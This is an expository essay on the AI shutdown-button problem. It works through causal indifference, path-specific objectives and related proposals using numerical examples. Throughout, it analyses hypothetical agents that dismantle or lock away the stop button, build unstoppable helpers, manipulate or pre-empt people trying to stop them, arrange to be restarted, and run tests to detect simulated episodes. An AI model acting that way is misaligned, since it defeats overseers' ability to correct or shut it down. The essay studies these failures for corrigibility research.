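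If the agent works, people press the button with probability 0.4, so the unpressed case has weight 0.6. At that weight, working scores 8, blocking and provoking score 7.4 each, and building the helper scores 6.6. Of the four first moves, working is therefore the best response to the press probability it produces. The agent uses the true probability of a press and still has no motive to change it. But if people trusted the agent and pressed with probability only 0.1, the unpressed case would have weight 0.9 and the agent would build the helper.

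Taylor's own example shows what can happen when no single action is stable. The agent has four options:

| Action | Effect on the button | Utility if unpressed | Utility if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | Nobody presses | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Pressed | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | People press | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | Nobody can press | 9 | 0 |

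If the agent shuts down at once, nobody presses the button, and with the button fixed as unpressed, the agent would do better to make 10 paperclips. If it makes the paperclips, people press the button, and with the button fixed as pressed, it would do better to shut down. Pressing or destroying the button is always worse than an alternative that takes less effort, as intended. The only stable behaviour is to choose between shutting down and making paperclips at random, with equal probability. The chance of a press is then 0.5, and both actions appear to be worth 5.

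Both actions are actually worth 0, because people press the button whenever the agent makes paperclips and never when it shuts down. But the agent calculates as if the button were independent of its choice.

A longer game gives a milder version of the same result. The agent has ten steps, and people press the button after the eighth paperclip. Utility is the number of paperclips if they never press, and the number of steps the agent spends shut down if they do. Taylor first proposed stopping after seven or eight paperclips with equal probability. She then noticed that a better response to the resulting presses would be to make eight, check the button, and continue if nobody had pressed it. A commenter worked out a mix that avoids this problem. The agent shuts down at once with probability 4/9 and makes paperclips until people press with probability 5/9. It expects a utility of 50/9, or about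 5.6, but actually gets 10/9, or about 1.1.

*A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, a forum post replying to Taylor's, suggests a simpler way to cut the link, which is to take the probability of a press from a preset way of behaving that the agent doesn't optimise. A commenter points out that the preset behaviour may be nothing like the agent's own. If it consists of random actions that never lead people to press the button, the agent will be confident that no press is coming and will put no effort into checking the button.

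The proposal also fixes only the weights on the button's states, and still conditions on each state when it calculates that state's value. A comment added three years later shows that this leaves the proposal open to the lottery trick that Arbital describes. A design that fixes the weights must therefore also intervene on the button when it calculates the value of each state.

### A die that jams the button

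All these rules depart from ordinary expected utility. In 2016 Taylor described a device that produces causal indifference without such a departure.

The designers attach a hidden mechanism to the button, controlled by a three-sided die. The agent can see the button but never the die. With a tiny probability ε, the die lands on a, and the mechanism jams the button so that no force can press it. With the same probability ε, it lands on b, and the mechanism presses the button by itself. Otherwise the mechanism does nothing, and people can press the button as usual.

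The agent's utility is q × U_N if the die lands on a, (1 − q) × U_S if it lands on b, and zero otherwise. Its expected utility is therefore

ε × (q × E[U_N | do(unpressed)] + (1 − q) × E[U_S | do(pressed)]).

The mechanism sets the button from outside, regardless of what people are doing, so it physically carries out the intervention. The factor ε is the same for every plan, so it doesn't affect how the plans are ranked.

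Before the button settles, the agent has no reason to press or protect it, because physical force makes no difference in the only cases the agent cares about. It does have reason to gather resources and to postpone important decisions until it can see the button and know which goal counts. If it sees a press, the die cannot have landed on a, so the U_N term must be zero and the agent pursues U_S.

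The agent does so even though people almost certainly pressed the button. If ε is one in a million and people press 40% of the time, the probability that the mechanism caused a given press is about 2.5 in a million. The agent bases its actions entirely on that possibility, because its utility is zero in all the others.

The weight q connects this device to the older proposals. If q is very close to 1, the agent chooses its first action almost as if only U_N with the button up mattered. This is a variant of utility indifference that intervenes instead of conditioning. The agent builds the unstoppable helper, as any agent with q above 5/6 would, but still shuts down after a press, because U_S is then the only term its actions can affect. If q equals the true probability that nobody presses, which depends on what the agent does, the device reproduces the fixed point of factoring out. The drawback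 of every version is that the agent disregards nearly all the ways the world might actually go, which affects the bets it accepts.

### Conditions for obedience

Carey and Everitt compare the two kinds of indifference in a single framework, and Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, restates both results with the same conditions. The framework includes the human's utility, which the 2015 model leaves out. It also separates the agent's decision to shut down from shutdown itself, which requires the agent and all its helpers to stop. Under the shutdown utility, the agent loses k if anything is still running and nothing otherwise.

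Proposition 16 gives conditions under which some value of k makes a utility-indifferent agent obedient and safe. Proposition 17 does the same for a causally indifferent agent that gives both cases equal weight.

| Assumption | Utility indifference (Proposition 16) | Causal indifference (Proposition 17) |
|---|---|---|
| People ask for shutdown whenever they should | After every first action that is best for U_N given no request | Under every optimal plan, once k is large enough |
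| Obedience is possible | After every such first action | Under at least one plan |
| Each instruction has some chance of occurring | Under every plan | Not needed |
| Shutdown does people no harm on average | Under every plan | Under the optimal plans, once k is large enough |
| Result | The agent obeys the requests that people actually make | The agent obeys any request, including one set from outside |

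The methods treat helpers differently because they rest on different assumptions about whether obedience is possible. Once the agent has built the unstoppable helper, no second action can shut everything down. A utility-indifferent agent still builds it because the compensation cancels the penalty, so the helper scores 11 for every k and working scores 10. The proposition therefore requires that no such first move exists. For a causally indifferent agent, working scores 10 + 0 and the helper scores 11 − k, so any penalty k above 1 rules the helper out. Carey and Everitt need only assume that the agent has some obedient plan, which the penalty then leads it to choose.

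Causal indifference also doesn't require a minimum chance that the button is pressed, because an intervention is well defined even for an event that never happens. In Holtman's car factory, where the compensation formula divided by zero, causal indifference would only require working out what the agent could produce if something held the button up.

The penalty may have to be very large, however. The proof uses a k greater than twice the best attainable normal utility, divided by the chance that a disobedient plan leaves something running. If the best normal utility is 11 and some plan has a 1% chance of leaving a helper running, the proof needs k above 2,200, though a smaller value will often do. An agent with a penalty of 2,200 would give up all its normal work to remove that 1% risk, since 0.01 × 2,200 = 22 outweighs 11. The proposition guarantees obedience but does not establish how much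 useful work the agent will still do.

Both propositions also assume, without proving it, that an indifferent agent leaves people able and willing to ask for shutdown when they should. Carey and Everitt give an example where manipulating the operator brings a small direct gain in reward, and agents built with either method manipulate. Such an agent has no motive to change the operator's request, but nothing stops it from doing so while pursuing other rewards.

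### Path-specific objectives

Causal indifference is one example of a more general method. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start from what they call delicate parts of the world. A part is delicate if designers can't easily write a good reward for it and an agent could easily harm it by trying to influence it. Their examples include the political beliefs of people who use a recommendation system. A person's decision to press a shutdown button also fits the description, since the designers would otherwise have to specify when people ought to press it.

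The agent maximises only the part of its effect on reward that does not pass through the delicate part. To score an action, it compares the action with a default. It first works out what state the delicate part would reach if it took the default action. It then works out the reward from the action under evaluation, with the delicate part held in that state. In symbols, where Z is the delicate part and ā the default action, the score is the expected value of

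U(a, Z(ā)).

Z(ā) does not depend on a, so the action cannot affect the reward through the delicate part. Under the graphical test that Farquhar and colleagues use, an agent can have an incentive to control something only if the graph contains a directed path from its decision, through that thing, to its utility. They show in Proposition 1 that the path-specific objective leaves no such path through the delicate part.

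Unlike causal indifference, the path-specific version can keep the connection between presses and the events outside the agent's control that lead to them, because it calculates Z(ā) and the reward using the same chance events. If a fire would lead people to press the button under the default action, the agent evaluates its own action in the case of a fire with the button pressed. With a fixed q, the agent treats presses as equally likely with and without a fire.

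The default policy has to be sensible. Suppose the delicate part is the button, the agent uses the plain switching utility, and the default is to do the work. People then press with probability 0.4, and the scores are 8 for working, 7.4 for blocking and for provoking, and 6.6 for building the helper, so the agent works. If the default is instead to stand idle, and people never press the button when the machine is idle, the scores are 10 for working, 9 for blocking and for provoking, and 11 for building the helper, so the agent builds the helper. Farquhar and colleagues consider a trusted default policy the most principled choice. Where designers can't simulate one, they suggest using a rule for how the delicate part usually develops, or holding it in its present state. If the button is unpressed, holding it in that state again means ignoring the possibility of a press.

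In a small test, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and earns 10. An agent with a path-specific objective plans as if it could not move the person, so it takes the long path and earns 1. If the person is already in the river, it takes the short path. A well-designed shutdown agent would treat the button the same way, responding to its actual state without trying to change it.

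Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier proposals fit this pattern. One is Taylor's factoring out, which they extend to many time steps and other choices of default. Another is a recommendation system that learns a model of its users' preferences and then freezes that model, so that changing the users earns it no reward.

Later work has used the same incentive analysis, though not always the objective itself. *MONA* (2025) applies the graphical test to a training method in which the agent optimises each action only for the current step's rewards, including a reward for approval. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control the states and rewards of all later steps, while an agent trained this way has such an incentive only for the current step. If people could press a button only at a later step, then by the same test the agent would have no incentive to influence the press, except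 insofar as doing so affected its present approval. Hudson's 2025 rule is closer to causal indifference, but it fixes the agent's response to the button instead of the button's state.

Path-specific objectives pose two practical difficulties. Beyond a single time step, designers can't measure path-specific effects through experiments alone, because nobody can observe a world in which the agent takes one action while the button behaves as if the agent had taken another. They need a simulator or further assumptions about how the world works. They also need the delicate part to be stable, meaning that an agent with no interest in it is unlikely to damage it by accident.

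In a simulated recommendation system, users' preferences are unstable because users become more interested in whatever topics the system shows them. Training with a path-specific objective slowed this drift compared with ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even recommending articles at random changed preferences somewhat. A shutdown button can be unstable in the same way. If people press it with a remote-controlled arm, an agent with no wish to prevent a press may still take the arm apart for its metal.

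## What goes wrong when the assumed independence is false

A causally indifferent agent scores its plans as if the state of the button were independent of the events that lead up to a press. This removes its motive to influence the button, but the assumption is false. People press a stop button for reasons, they have to reach for it first, and they react if it doesn't work. When Taylor described the die that jams or presses the button in rare cases, she also gave two reasons why the design fails. Other participants in the same discussions found two more failures.

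### Bad bets

Suppose a hand is on the button 40% of the time. The button always works and can't be pressed without a hand on it, so the agent receives the signal "pressed" exactly when a hand is there. A bookmaker offers the agent a bet that pays 3 if there is a hand on the button or a "pressed" signal but not both, and costs 1 otherwise. Neither ever occurs without the other, so anyone who takes the bet loses 1.

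The agent works out the value of the bet with the button held up and again with it held down. It keeps the chance of a hand at 0.4 in both calculations.

| Button | Chance that hand and signal disagree | Expected value of the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Held up | 0.4 (a hand is there) | 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 |
| Held down | 0.6 (no hand is there) | 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 1 = 1.4 |

With q = 1/2, the agent expects to gain 1 and accepts. This assumes that money is equally useful for both goals. If money is useless for the shutdown goal, only the first row counts, and the agent still expects to gain 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

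It doesn't help the agent to look at the hand first. The intervention sets the signal regardless of the hand, so a hand is equally likely in both suppositions, and Bayes' rule leaves the weight on the unpressed case unchanged:

q × P(hand) / (q × P(hand) + (1 − q) × P(hand)) = q.

Carey gave an example in 2018 in which a finger on the button leads to a press about 99% of the time. The agent sees the finger, and somebody offers to sell it a coupon that pays $1 if the button stays unpressed. The coupon's expected value is about a cent, but the agent will pay up to 50 cents for it. Carey worries that other agents could make such offers repeatedly and take the agent's resources.

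In Taylor's version, the agent knows that it will almost certainly lose the bet, but losing doesn't reduce its utility, which is zero in those cases anyway. The loss falls on the people who wanted it to do something useful with the money.

A better choice of q doesn't solve the problem. If the designers set q to 0.6, the true chance that nobody presses, the agent puts the chance of disagreement at 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 and values the bet at 0.92. The agent now has the right probability for the button alone, but it still treats the button as independent of the hand.

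The same error makes the agent refuse good bets. If the bookmaker reverses the stakes, so that the bet pays 1 for agreement and costs 3 for disagreement, the agent turns down a certain gain. *Stop buttons and causal graphs*, a forum post that reinvents causal indifference, now opens with a note that the design is obsolete because the agent will make the wrong side bets about the button. Ordinary decisions, such as hiring a crew for tomorrow or ordering fuel, are also bets on whether people will have stopped the machine by then.

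Decision theorists make a more general version of this complaint. *Dutch-Booking CDT* concerns causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it causes and disregards what it is merely evidence for. The post argues that if such an agent's causal expectations differ from those it would get by conditioning, somebody can offer it a Dutch book, a set of bets that it accepts one by one and that together guarantee a loss. Its author has since replaced this argument with a better one. In the shutdown problem, the designers create this difference in expectations on purpose, because it stops the agent from managing the news.

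Carey's repair is to intervene on the hand and the signal together. The agent weights each combination by its probability under some preset policy π′ and maximises

Σ P(s | π′) × E[U_s | do(s), π].

Here s runs over the four combinations of hand and signal, π is the policy under evaluation, and U_s is U_N or U_S depending on the signal. If the button always works, only the two combinations in which hand and signal agree have nonzero weight, so the bet scores −1 and the agent refuses it. The weights come from π′, so the agent still can't improve its score by making a press more or less likely.

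The repair makes the agent's obedience depend on its beliefs. If a faulty model leads the agent to believe that no press is coming, U_S gets almost no weight, and the agent has no reason to avoid the unstoppable helper. Carey considers this fatal, since a shutdown button is meant to stop a malfunctioning AI. His next version therefore reserves a fixed weight, a, for cases where the button is pressed, whatever the agent believes, and uses the learned weights for the rest.

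Always giving some weight to a press brings back some of the bad bets. The agent builds the unstoppable helper once the unpressed case has a weight above 5/6, so an agent that is sure nobody will press avoids building it only if a, the weight it still gives to a press, is above 1/6. But with a at 1/6, the same agent would pay up to about 17 cents for a coupon that pays $1 after a press, even though it is sure the coupon is worthless. Carey suspects that every rule that always gives some weight to a press has this problem. Such bets do little harm if the agent can shut down safely with the resources it already has, because extra money then has no value to it in the pressed case. They could do great harm in a volatile world, where keeping the button working takes a lot of resources.

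### Deals that depend on the signal

An outsider can also exploit the agent with a promise that depends on the signal alone. A commenter in the 2014 thread about "Corrigibility" raised this against Soares's formula and credited the trick to Benja, presumably Benja Fallenstein, one of the paper's authors. Suppose people are sure to press the button and nothing affects U_N except a deal in which the agent gives up 1 unit of U_N now and gets 2 back if a certain condition holds.

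After a press, Soares's formula gives the agent U_S plus the normal utility it would expect if the button were unpressed. The commenter noticed that the value of the deal then depends on its wording. The agent refuses if the outsider promises to pay when the agent observes something other than what it is certain to observe. It accepts if the outsider promises to pay when the observation is not on the list of those that count as a press, because supposing the button unpressed takes the observation off that list without changing the observation itself.

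Soares agreed and restated the point by dividing what the agent observes into the signal and everything else, including whether people seem to be pressing the button. The intervention changes only the signal.

| The outsider pays 2 units if | When the agent supposes the signal is "unpressed" | Value of the deal |
|---|---|---|
| people do not press the button | people still press it, so the outsider pays nothing | −1 |
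| the signal reads "unpressed" | the outsider pays | −1 + 2 = 1 |

The agent refuses the first deal and accepts the second, although it would lose 1 unit and gain nothing from either. Soares conceded that the agent is open to blackmail. Nobody threatens anything in these deals, and the commenter admitted that "blackmail" probably needed to be replaced with a better word.

The pure causal rule has the same weakness. Accepting the second deal raises E[U_N | do(unpressed)] by 1 and does not change the U_S term, so the score rises by q. If people press with probability r, the deal's expected value is 2 × (1 − r) − 1. This is a gain on average when r is below one half and a certain loss when r = 1, but the agent values the deal at 1 whatever r is. The outsider can also ask for any amount. When a press is certain, the outsider can promise 1,000 units without ever having to deliver them, and the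 agent will give up 999 for that promise.

As a fix, Soares suggested having the agent act as if nothing else in the world could depend on the signal. The agent would then not believe that the outsider could read the signal and pay accordingly. He added that this "sounds really difficult to set up and horribly hacky". Another problem is that an obedient helper also has to depend on the signal. If the agent acted as if no helper could respond to the signal, it would see no benefit in building one that did, and causal indifference would lose its main advantage over the compensation formula. The commenter considered a rule against deals that exist only because of some feature of the agent's own algorithm, found it too rigid, and wondered whether a probabilistic version might work.

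The reader's formula that Soares had restated does not have this weakness. It leaves the signal unchanged and supposes only that the agent then takes the second action that is best for the other goal. When a press is certain, both deals lose 1 unit of U_N, so the agent refuses both. But an outsider can bribe this agent to interfere with the button. If the agent loses less than 1 unit of U_N by blocking the button, it will accept the second deal, block the button and collect the 2 units. A causally indifferent agent accepts the deal and loses U_N as a result, but it has no reason to interfere with the button afterwards.

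### Preventing resistance

People who press a stop button and see the machine keep running will try something else, such as cutting the power or, in Taylor's example, using bombs. Taylor credits Yudkowsky with pointing out what this means for a causally indifferent agent.

The U_N term describes a world in which the button stays up no matter how hard anyone pushes it. In some of these cases, people push the button, see it fail and try other ways of stopping the agent, which interferes with its work. The agent therefore prefers a plan that prevents this interference, for example by manipulating people psychologically.

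Suppose that the work is worth 10 if nobody interferes and 2 if people attack the machine. They try to press the button 40% of the time, and if it fails, they attack. With the button held up, the agent expects

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8.

If the agent can prevent the attack by giving up 1 unit of U_N, it expects 9. It would give up to 3.2 units, whatever the value of q, as long as the precaution doesn't affect U_S.

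In reality, the button almost always works, so people can shut the agent down without a bomb. But the agent has to take its precautions before it sees the signal, so it has already manipulated people to prevent an attack that would almost never have come. If the button does jam one day, people may no longer be able or willing to use the bomb as a backup.

An agent with accurate beliefs could have the same motive, but it would be much weaker. If the button fails once in a thousand presses, preventing the attack is worth 0.4 × 0.001 × 8 = 0.0032 units. Supposing that the button always fails makes the motive a thousand times stronger. The motive grows further once the agent sees a hand on the button, because an attack is then certain in the case where the button stays up. As Carey describes it, the agent gives half its weight to the possibility that the button is jammed just when people are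 preparing to take the agent apart, so it has reason to spend heavily on defending itself.

Taylor considered telling people not to use bombs if the button fails, but called this solution brittle and unrealistic. People would have to leave a machine running after they had tried to stop it, and the agent would have to believe that they would do so. The fix Soares suggested for deals would not help either, because people could see that the machine was still running even if nobody could read the signal.

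Carey's learned weights weaken the motive. If a hand leads to a press 99% of the time, the case where there is a hand but the button stays up has a weight of only 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004, while the case without a hand has a weight of 0.6. Before it sees a hand, the agent will give up only about 0.05 units of U_N to prevent an attack, instead of 3.2.

Once the agent sees a hand, whether the repair works depends on how the precaution affects the shutdown goal. The agent now gives a weight of 0.01 to everything in U_N, including both the precaution's benefit and the normal work it uses up. If the precaution uses up only normal work, the agent still takes it. If it also makes shutdown worse by more than about 0.08 units, the agent leaves people alone. Carey accordingly expects that a superintelligent maximiser would still defend itself, while an agent that optimised less hard would not bother.

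### Ignored warnings

The agent in *Stop buttons and causal graphs* doesn't use a hand moving towards the button to predict a press, and it switches off only when it sees the button pressed. It still cares about the state of the button. In one of the post's examples, a broken circuit breaker has disabled the button. An agent that is sure nobody will press the button considers fixing the breaker a waste of time, while an agent that gives each state of the button a weight of 50% will give up a little to fix it, because it wants to know which goal to pursue.

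A reply to *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, the post in which Taylor factored out the button, reduces this behaviour to a small game. The agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and then makes either a staple or a paperclip. After that, the button is pressed if the coin landed heads and left alone if it landed tails. The agent is rewarded for a paperclip if the button is pressed and for a staple if it is not, and gets nothing otherwise. The sensible policy is to make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails.

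Let the paperclip be worth 3 and the staple 2. The chance of a press is one half whatever the agent does, so factoring out gives each state of the button its true weight. The agent's score for a policy is therefore

½ × 3 × P(paperclip) + ½ × 2 × P(staple).

| Policy | Score the agent calculates | What the policy earns on average |
|---|---|---|
| Always make a paperclip | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Always make a staple | 1 | 1 |
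| Paperclip after heads, staple after tails | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Staple after heads, paperclip after tails | 1.25 | 0 |

The agent always makes a paperclip. It gives the best and worst policies the same score because its calculation treats the coin it has seen as independent of the button. All four policies tie only if paperclips and staples are worth the same, and then the agent may choose the sensible policy but has no reason to prefer it.

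One participant thought the agent was doing what its designers had asked by ignoring the coin, because the coin matters only through its effect on the button and the designers want the agent to ignore effects that pass through the button. The reply was that the agent in the example fails a further requirement. It should be able to react to events correlated with a press, as long as it does not try to influence the press.

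The second participant considered a more realistic case, in which people visibly reach for the button several steps before they press it. They may be reaching for it because lightning has struck the AI, or because the AI has started making far too many paperclips. A well-built agent might conclude from their movements that its goal was probably wrong, and begin a safe shutdown at once to avoid further damage.

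The difference could matter a lot for heavy machinery. Suppose that an agent running a crane can secure its load, which loses 2 units of value if work continues and gains 3 units if the agent is shut down. At q = 0.7, the expected gain is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 and the expected loss is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, so the agent leaves the load hanging. It leaves the load hanging even when somebody's hand is on the button and a press is 99% likely. Designers could lower q until the agent secured the load, but the agent would then do so all day, however unlikely a press was.

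The first participant's argument conflates the agent's influence on the button with the coin's. The designers want the agent to ignore its own effect on the button, but in this game it has none, because the coin alone decides whether the button is pressed. An agent that responded to the coin would therefore earn more without influencing anyone. The agent is required to ignore the coin because the method removes the agent's link to the button by cutting every link into it, including the coin's.

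The path-specific objective, which takes the button's state from a default action, keeps the link between the button and the coin, so after heads the agent plans for a press and makes a paperclip. This works less well for warnings that the agent has caused than for those it hasn't, such as lightning. If people are reaching for the button because the agent made too many paperclips, and the default policy would have made fewer, the button would not have been pressed under the default. The agent therefore plans for an unpressed button even when it can see that someone is about to press it.

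Carey's learned weights also solve the coin game once the coin is one of the factored-out variables, but with the overconfidence described earlier. The second participant said that Taylor knew of another version that heeds warnings but would have an incentive to rewrite itself. The participant added that if no method could do this robustly, that would also be worth knowing.

### Planning for cases that almost never happen

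Taylor thought that bad bets and preventing resistance had the same cause. The agent ignores all the cases in which the die doesn't affect the button, which make up most of the actual probability, so it acts as if it had strange beliefs about how the button relates to people's intentions.

The die provides a way to check this. With q = 1/2, the bet on hand and signal gains 1 on average when the mechanism sets the button and loses 1 when it does not. If ε is the chance that the mechanism jams the button, and also the chance that it presses it, the bet is really worth

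2ε × 1 + (1 − 2ε) × (−1) = 4ε − 1.

With ε at one in a million, this is almost exactly −1. The bet breaks even at ε = 1/4, and at ε = 1/2, where the mechanism sets the button every time, it is worth the 1 unit that the agent expects. The loss therefore comes from the cases that the agent ignores, as Taylor's diagnosis implies. Designers can't solve the problem by raising ε, because even at the break-even point the button would fail to respond to people half the time.

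The deal that pays if the signal reads "unpressed" fits the diagnosis too. If people are certain to press, the outsider pays only when the mechanism jams the button, so the deal is really worth 2ε − 1.

The coin game fits only the second half of the diagnosis. The agent uses the correct probability of a press and includes every case that really occurs, but it also includes cases that never occur. Heads with a press and tails without one each happen half the time, yet the agent gives a quarter of its weight to each of the four combinations of coin and button. A rule can therefore have the right probability for a press and still be wrong about what accompanies it.

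The diagnosis explains the size of the agent's motive to prevent resistance, but not why the motive exists. It exists because people with bombs are an obstacle to U_N whenever the button might fail, and the agent's indifference covers only the button. Correcting the weights reduces the motive from 3.2 units to 0.0032 in the example above. That would be enough to deter an agent if manipulating people took much effort, but a capable agent might find it easy.

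Designers could return to conditioning, which would give the agent the true connection between the button and everything else. The agent would then bet sensibly on the hand and take the coin into account, but it would also manage the news again. It needs to use the connections it had no part in making while gaining nothing from those it could make itself. Taylor thought it would be better for indifference to use no causal counterfactual, including one simulated by a rare event, but was quite unsure whether such a form of indifference existed.

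## Choosing which event to treat as set from outside

An agent told to suppose that "the button is pressed" needs to know which event that means. A person decides to stop the machine, reaches for the button and pushes it down. A current runs along a wire, and a signal appears in the agent's computer. Designers can treat any of these events as set from outside, and their choice determines what the agent protects. The agent treats the chosen event as independent of anything earlier, so it loses nothing by damaging the earlier part of the sequence, but it still needs the later part to shut down safely.

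### A button worth more as spare parts

Suppose the agent can take the button apart and use the pieces in its work, which raises U_N from 10 to 10.5. With q = 1/2, ordinary work scores 7.5.

If the designers intervene on the signal in the computer, the agent supposes that the signal arrives even though there is no button left to send it. Safe shutdown is still worth 5, so dismantling the button scores

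0.5 × 10.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.75.

The agent takes the button apart. It would still obey the signal, but nobody can send it any more.

If the designers intervene on the button itself, the break comes after the intervened event. Holding the button down no longer produces a signal, and the agent can't tell a pressed button from an unpressed one. It has to do the same thing in both cases. If it always carries on working, it scores

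0.5 × 10.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.25.

If it always stops, it scores 2.5, assuming that stopping at once is worth nothing under the normal goal. Either way it scores less than 7.5, so it leaves the button alone. It would dismantle the button only if q were above 10/11.

The 2017 game in which Carey tested a compensation payment shows how much harm this incentive can do. The system has the wrong reward function one time in ten. If the button's parts are even slightly useful to it, the faulty system escapes shutdown and causes a loss of 50 in 5% of games. This lowers the average by 2.5, which is more than the maximum of 2 that people can gain in any game, so they cannot end up better off on average, whatever orders they give.

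An intervention on the signal leaves the agent's decision just as sensitive to small gains. With an intervention on the button, the agent weighs a gain of 0.25 from the parts against a loss of 2.5 from failing to shut down, so a small gain no longer determines its decision, though a large enough one still would.

An intervention on the button protects only the connection between the button and the agent. The agent in *Stop buttons and causal graphs* makes no serious effort to press its own button, but it won't avoid standing on the button if somebody leaves it on the floor. It also wouldn't object to locking the button in a room that people can't enter.

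### When people try to press and fail

Intervening late in the sequence also makes the agent plan for worlds where people try to press the button and nothing happens, which gives it a motive to prevent resistance. Armstrong similarly complained that earlier forms of indifference make an agent indifferent between people changing its goal and people trying to change it but failing. He wanted the agent to compare worlds where people choose differently.

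His solution, stratified indifference, sorts the possible cases by what people would have chosen if the agent had taken some default action. Let u and v be the two goals they can choose between. The score of an action a is

P(people choose u by default) × E[u after a, in the cases where they would have chosen u]

\+ P(people choose v by default) × E[v after a, in the cases where they would have chosen v].

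In Armstrong's example, people are equally likely to choose goal u or goal v, and the agent holds a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of winning. If the ticket wins, the agent can spend the money to raise the chosen goal to 1. Otherwise u stays at 0 and v at 0.5. By default, the expected value is 0.1 when people choose u and 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 when they choose v. The agent's score is the average, 0.325.

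The agent could instead make people choose u exactly when the ticket wins. Under a compensation scheme that topped up v to match u, this trick would be worth 1, because u is always worth 1 when people choose it. Stratified indifference separates the cases where people would have chosen u anyway from the others. In the first group, the ticket still wins only 10% of the time, so u is worth 0.1. In the second, a win now makes the agent spend the money on u, which leaves v at 0.5. The trick scores 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the agent rejects it.

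The agent no longer manages the news, but it now cares about a choice that people may never make. A commenter pointed out that it would try to find out whether people would have shut it down if it had done nothing. If the agent knows that they would never shut down an idle machine, it may ignore them when they press the button because of something it has done. Armstrong acknowledged that the agent has no particular reason to preserve the mechanism through which people choose. Once it has learned what they would have chosen, it could dismantle the button and reuse the parts.

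### Intervening on the wish to press

In 2021 a forum writer who goes by tailcalled proposed moving the intervention to the person. The post, *Stop button*, gives the agent the utility function

U = B_s + V_f.

V is the normal goal, and B means that the button goes down and the agent shuts down, say within a minute. The subscript s means supposing that somebody tries to press the button, and f means supposing that nobody does. This is causal indifference with equal weights, except that it intervenes on what people want to do and lets the button respond as usual.

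The agent has no motive to block the button, because blocking it would add nothing to V_f, where nobody is trying to press it, and would ruin B_s. If the agent pressed the button itself, it would interrupt the work in V_f and add little to B_s, where a person is already about to press it. Persuading people wouldn't help either, because both terms fix what people want regardless of what the agent says.

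To compare the three places for the intervention, suppose that each move below raises U_N to 10.5, a successful shutdown is worth 5, and the agent learns what people want only through the button.

| First move | Intervention on the signal | Intervention on the button | Intervention on the wish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Take the button apart | 7.75 | 5.25 | 5.25 |
| Lock the button away | 7.75 | 7.75 | 5.25 |
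| Leave a crate on the button | 7.75 | 7.75 | 5.25 |
| Hide bad results from people | 7.75 | 7.75 | 7.75 |

The button is always down when the crate is on it. If the intervention is on the wish, the signal then carries no information about what people want, and the agent's best plan is to ignore it and carry on. That plan scores 5.25, so the agent keeps the crate off the button. Hiding bad results raises the agent's score under every version, because it changes only whether people come to want a shutdown.

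The agent will even protect the button from its owners. In one of the post's scenarios, a friendly AI is so successful that people destroy the button because they decide nobody should ever stop the AI. B_s is then low, because a person who changed their mind would have nothing to press. The AI does better by explaining why people should keep the button and letting them decide.

### Faults that the proposal's author admits

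The agent can never be sure that a person who wants to press the button will succeed, since the person might trip and die on the way. An agent that maximises B_s therefore has reason to watch people closely for any sign that they want to press it, and to press it for them once the agent is sure they do. The post's author doesn't consider this a terrible problem but would prefer an agent "less obsessed with the button". The agent also has reason to keep people alive, because dead people can't try to press the button, and it might do so even in conditions worse than death.

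A commenter pointed out that an agent this attentive to people might not need the button. Once it is confident that they don't want to stop it, it may destroy the button after all. The post's author agreed that this could happen if training episodes were long enough to cover the agent's whole plan.

Another commenter worried about mistaken signals. If the normal goal has far more at stake than B, the agent will stop only when it is very sure that it should. Suppose stopping correctly gains 1 and stopping by mistake loses 1,000. The agent then stops only if the chance that the attempt is genuine exceeds 99.9%, and until then it has reason to disable anything that might stop it sooner. The post's author accepted that designers would have to balance the risk of stopping by mistake against the risk of failing to stop.

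A more serious fault is that shutdown doesn't stop plans already in motion. In another scenario from the post, people press the button and the AI stops, but its drones go on to kill everyone and turn the world into paperclips. Both terms of the utility function are high in this case. The agent even has a small incentive to delegate its work, since an accidental button press could interrupt anything it is doing itself. In the comments, the author added that the agent could arrange to be restarted after each shutdown, which would satisfy B and leave it free to pursue V.

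These failures come from the narrow definition of B, which counts only whether this agent stops. In the running example, the unstoppable helper raises U_N to 11 and leaves B unchanged, so building it scores 8 and the agent does so. If the shutdown term also required helpers to stop, building one would score 5.5, as under causal indifference. The post suggests subtracting a measure of the agent's impact on the world after the button is pressed, but doesn't develop the idea.

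The post also leaves open whose wish should count in the definition of s. If any one person may stop the AI, it can operate only with everyone's consent. Designers could instead name one person or count only people nearby, though there might be nobody nearby.

### Can the agent tell that people's wishes are being set?

Most of the discussion under the post was a long exchange with Nate Soares, who was lead author on "Corrigibility" and posts as So8res. He asked the post's author to imagine two days. On Monday, the agent's prospects have worsened and shutdown looks attractive. It doesn't frighten people into pressing the button, because a human wish for shutdown doesn't count if the agent caused it. On Tuesday, the agent is building a machine to kill everyone, and people run for the button. It locks the doors, because their wish to shut it down also has ordinary causes and wasn't produced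 by an intervention. Soares wanted to know how the agent could treat Tuesday's wish as a reason to stop without also having a reason to create such a wish on Monday.

The reply was that the agent would learn the right behaviour from simulated episodes in which designers replace the model of human behaviour. In half of the episodes, somebody eventually tries to press the button whatever the agent does, and in the other half nobody ever does. Frightening people never changes which kind of episode the agent is in, so training doesn't reward it. Locking the doors lowers the score whenever somebody tries to press the button. The agent can't learn to lock the doors only when people have a visible reason to be angry, because in some episodes people try to stop it just after it provokes them.

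Soares objected that the agent would run tests. If it does something frightening and people stay calm, it can conclude that it is in an episode where nobody will press the button. Such tests would be useful to the agent because the post let people behave normally for a while before their wishes became fixed. Its author said this was a mistake in the description and insisted that the simulated wishes must never depend on the agent's actions.

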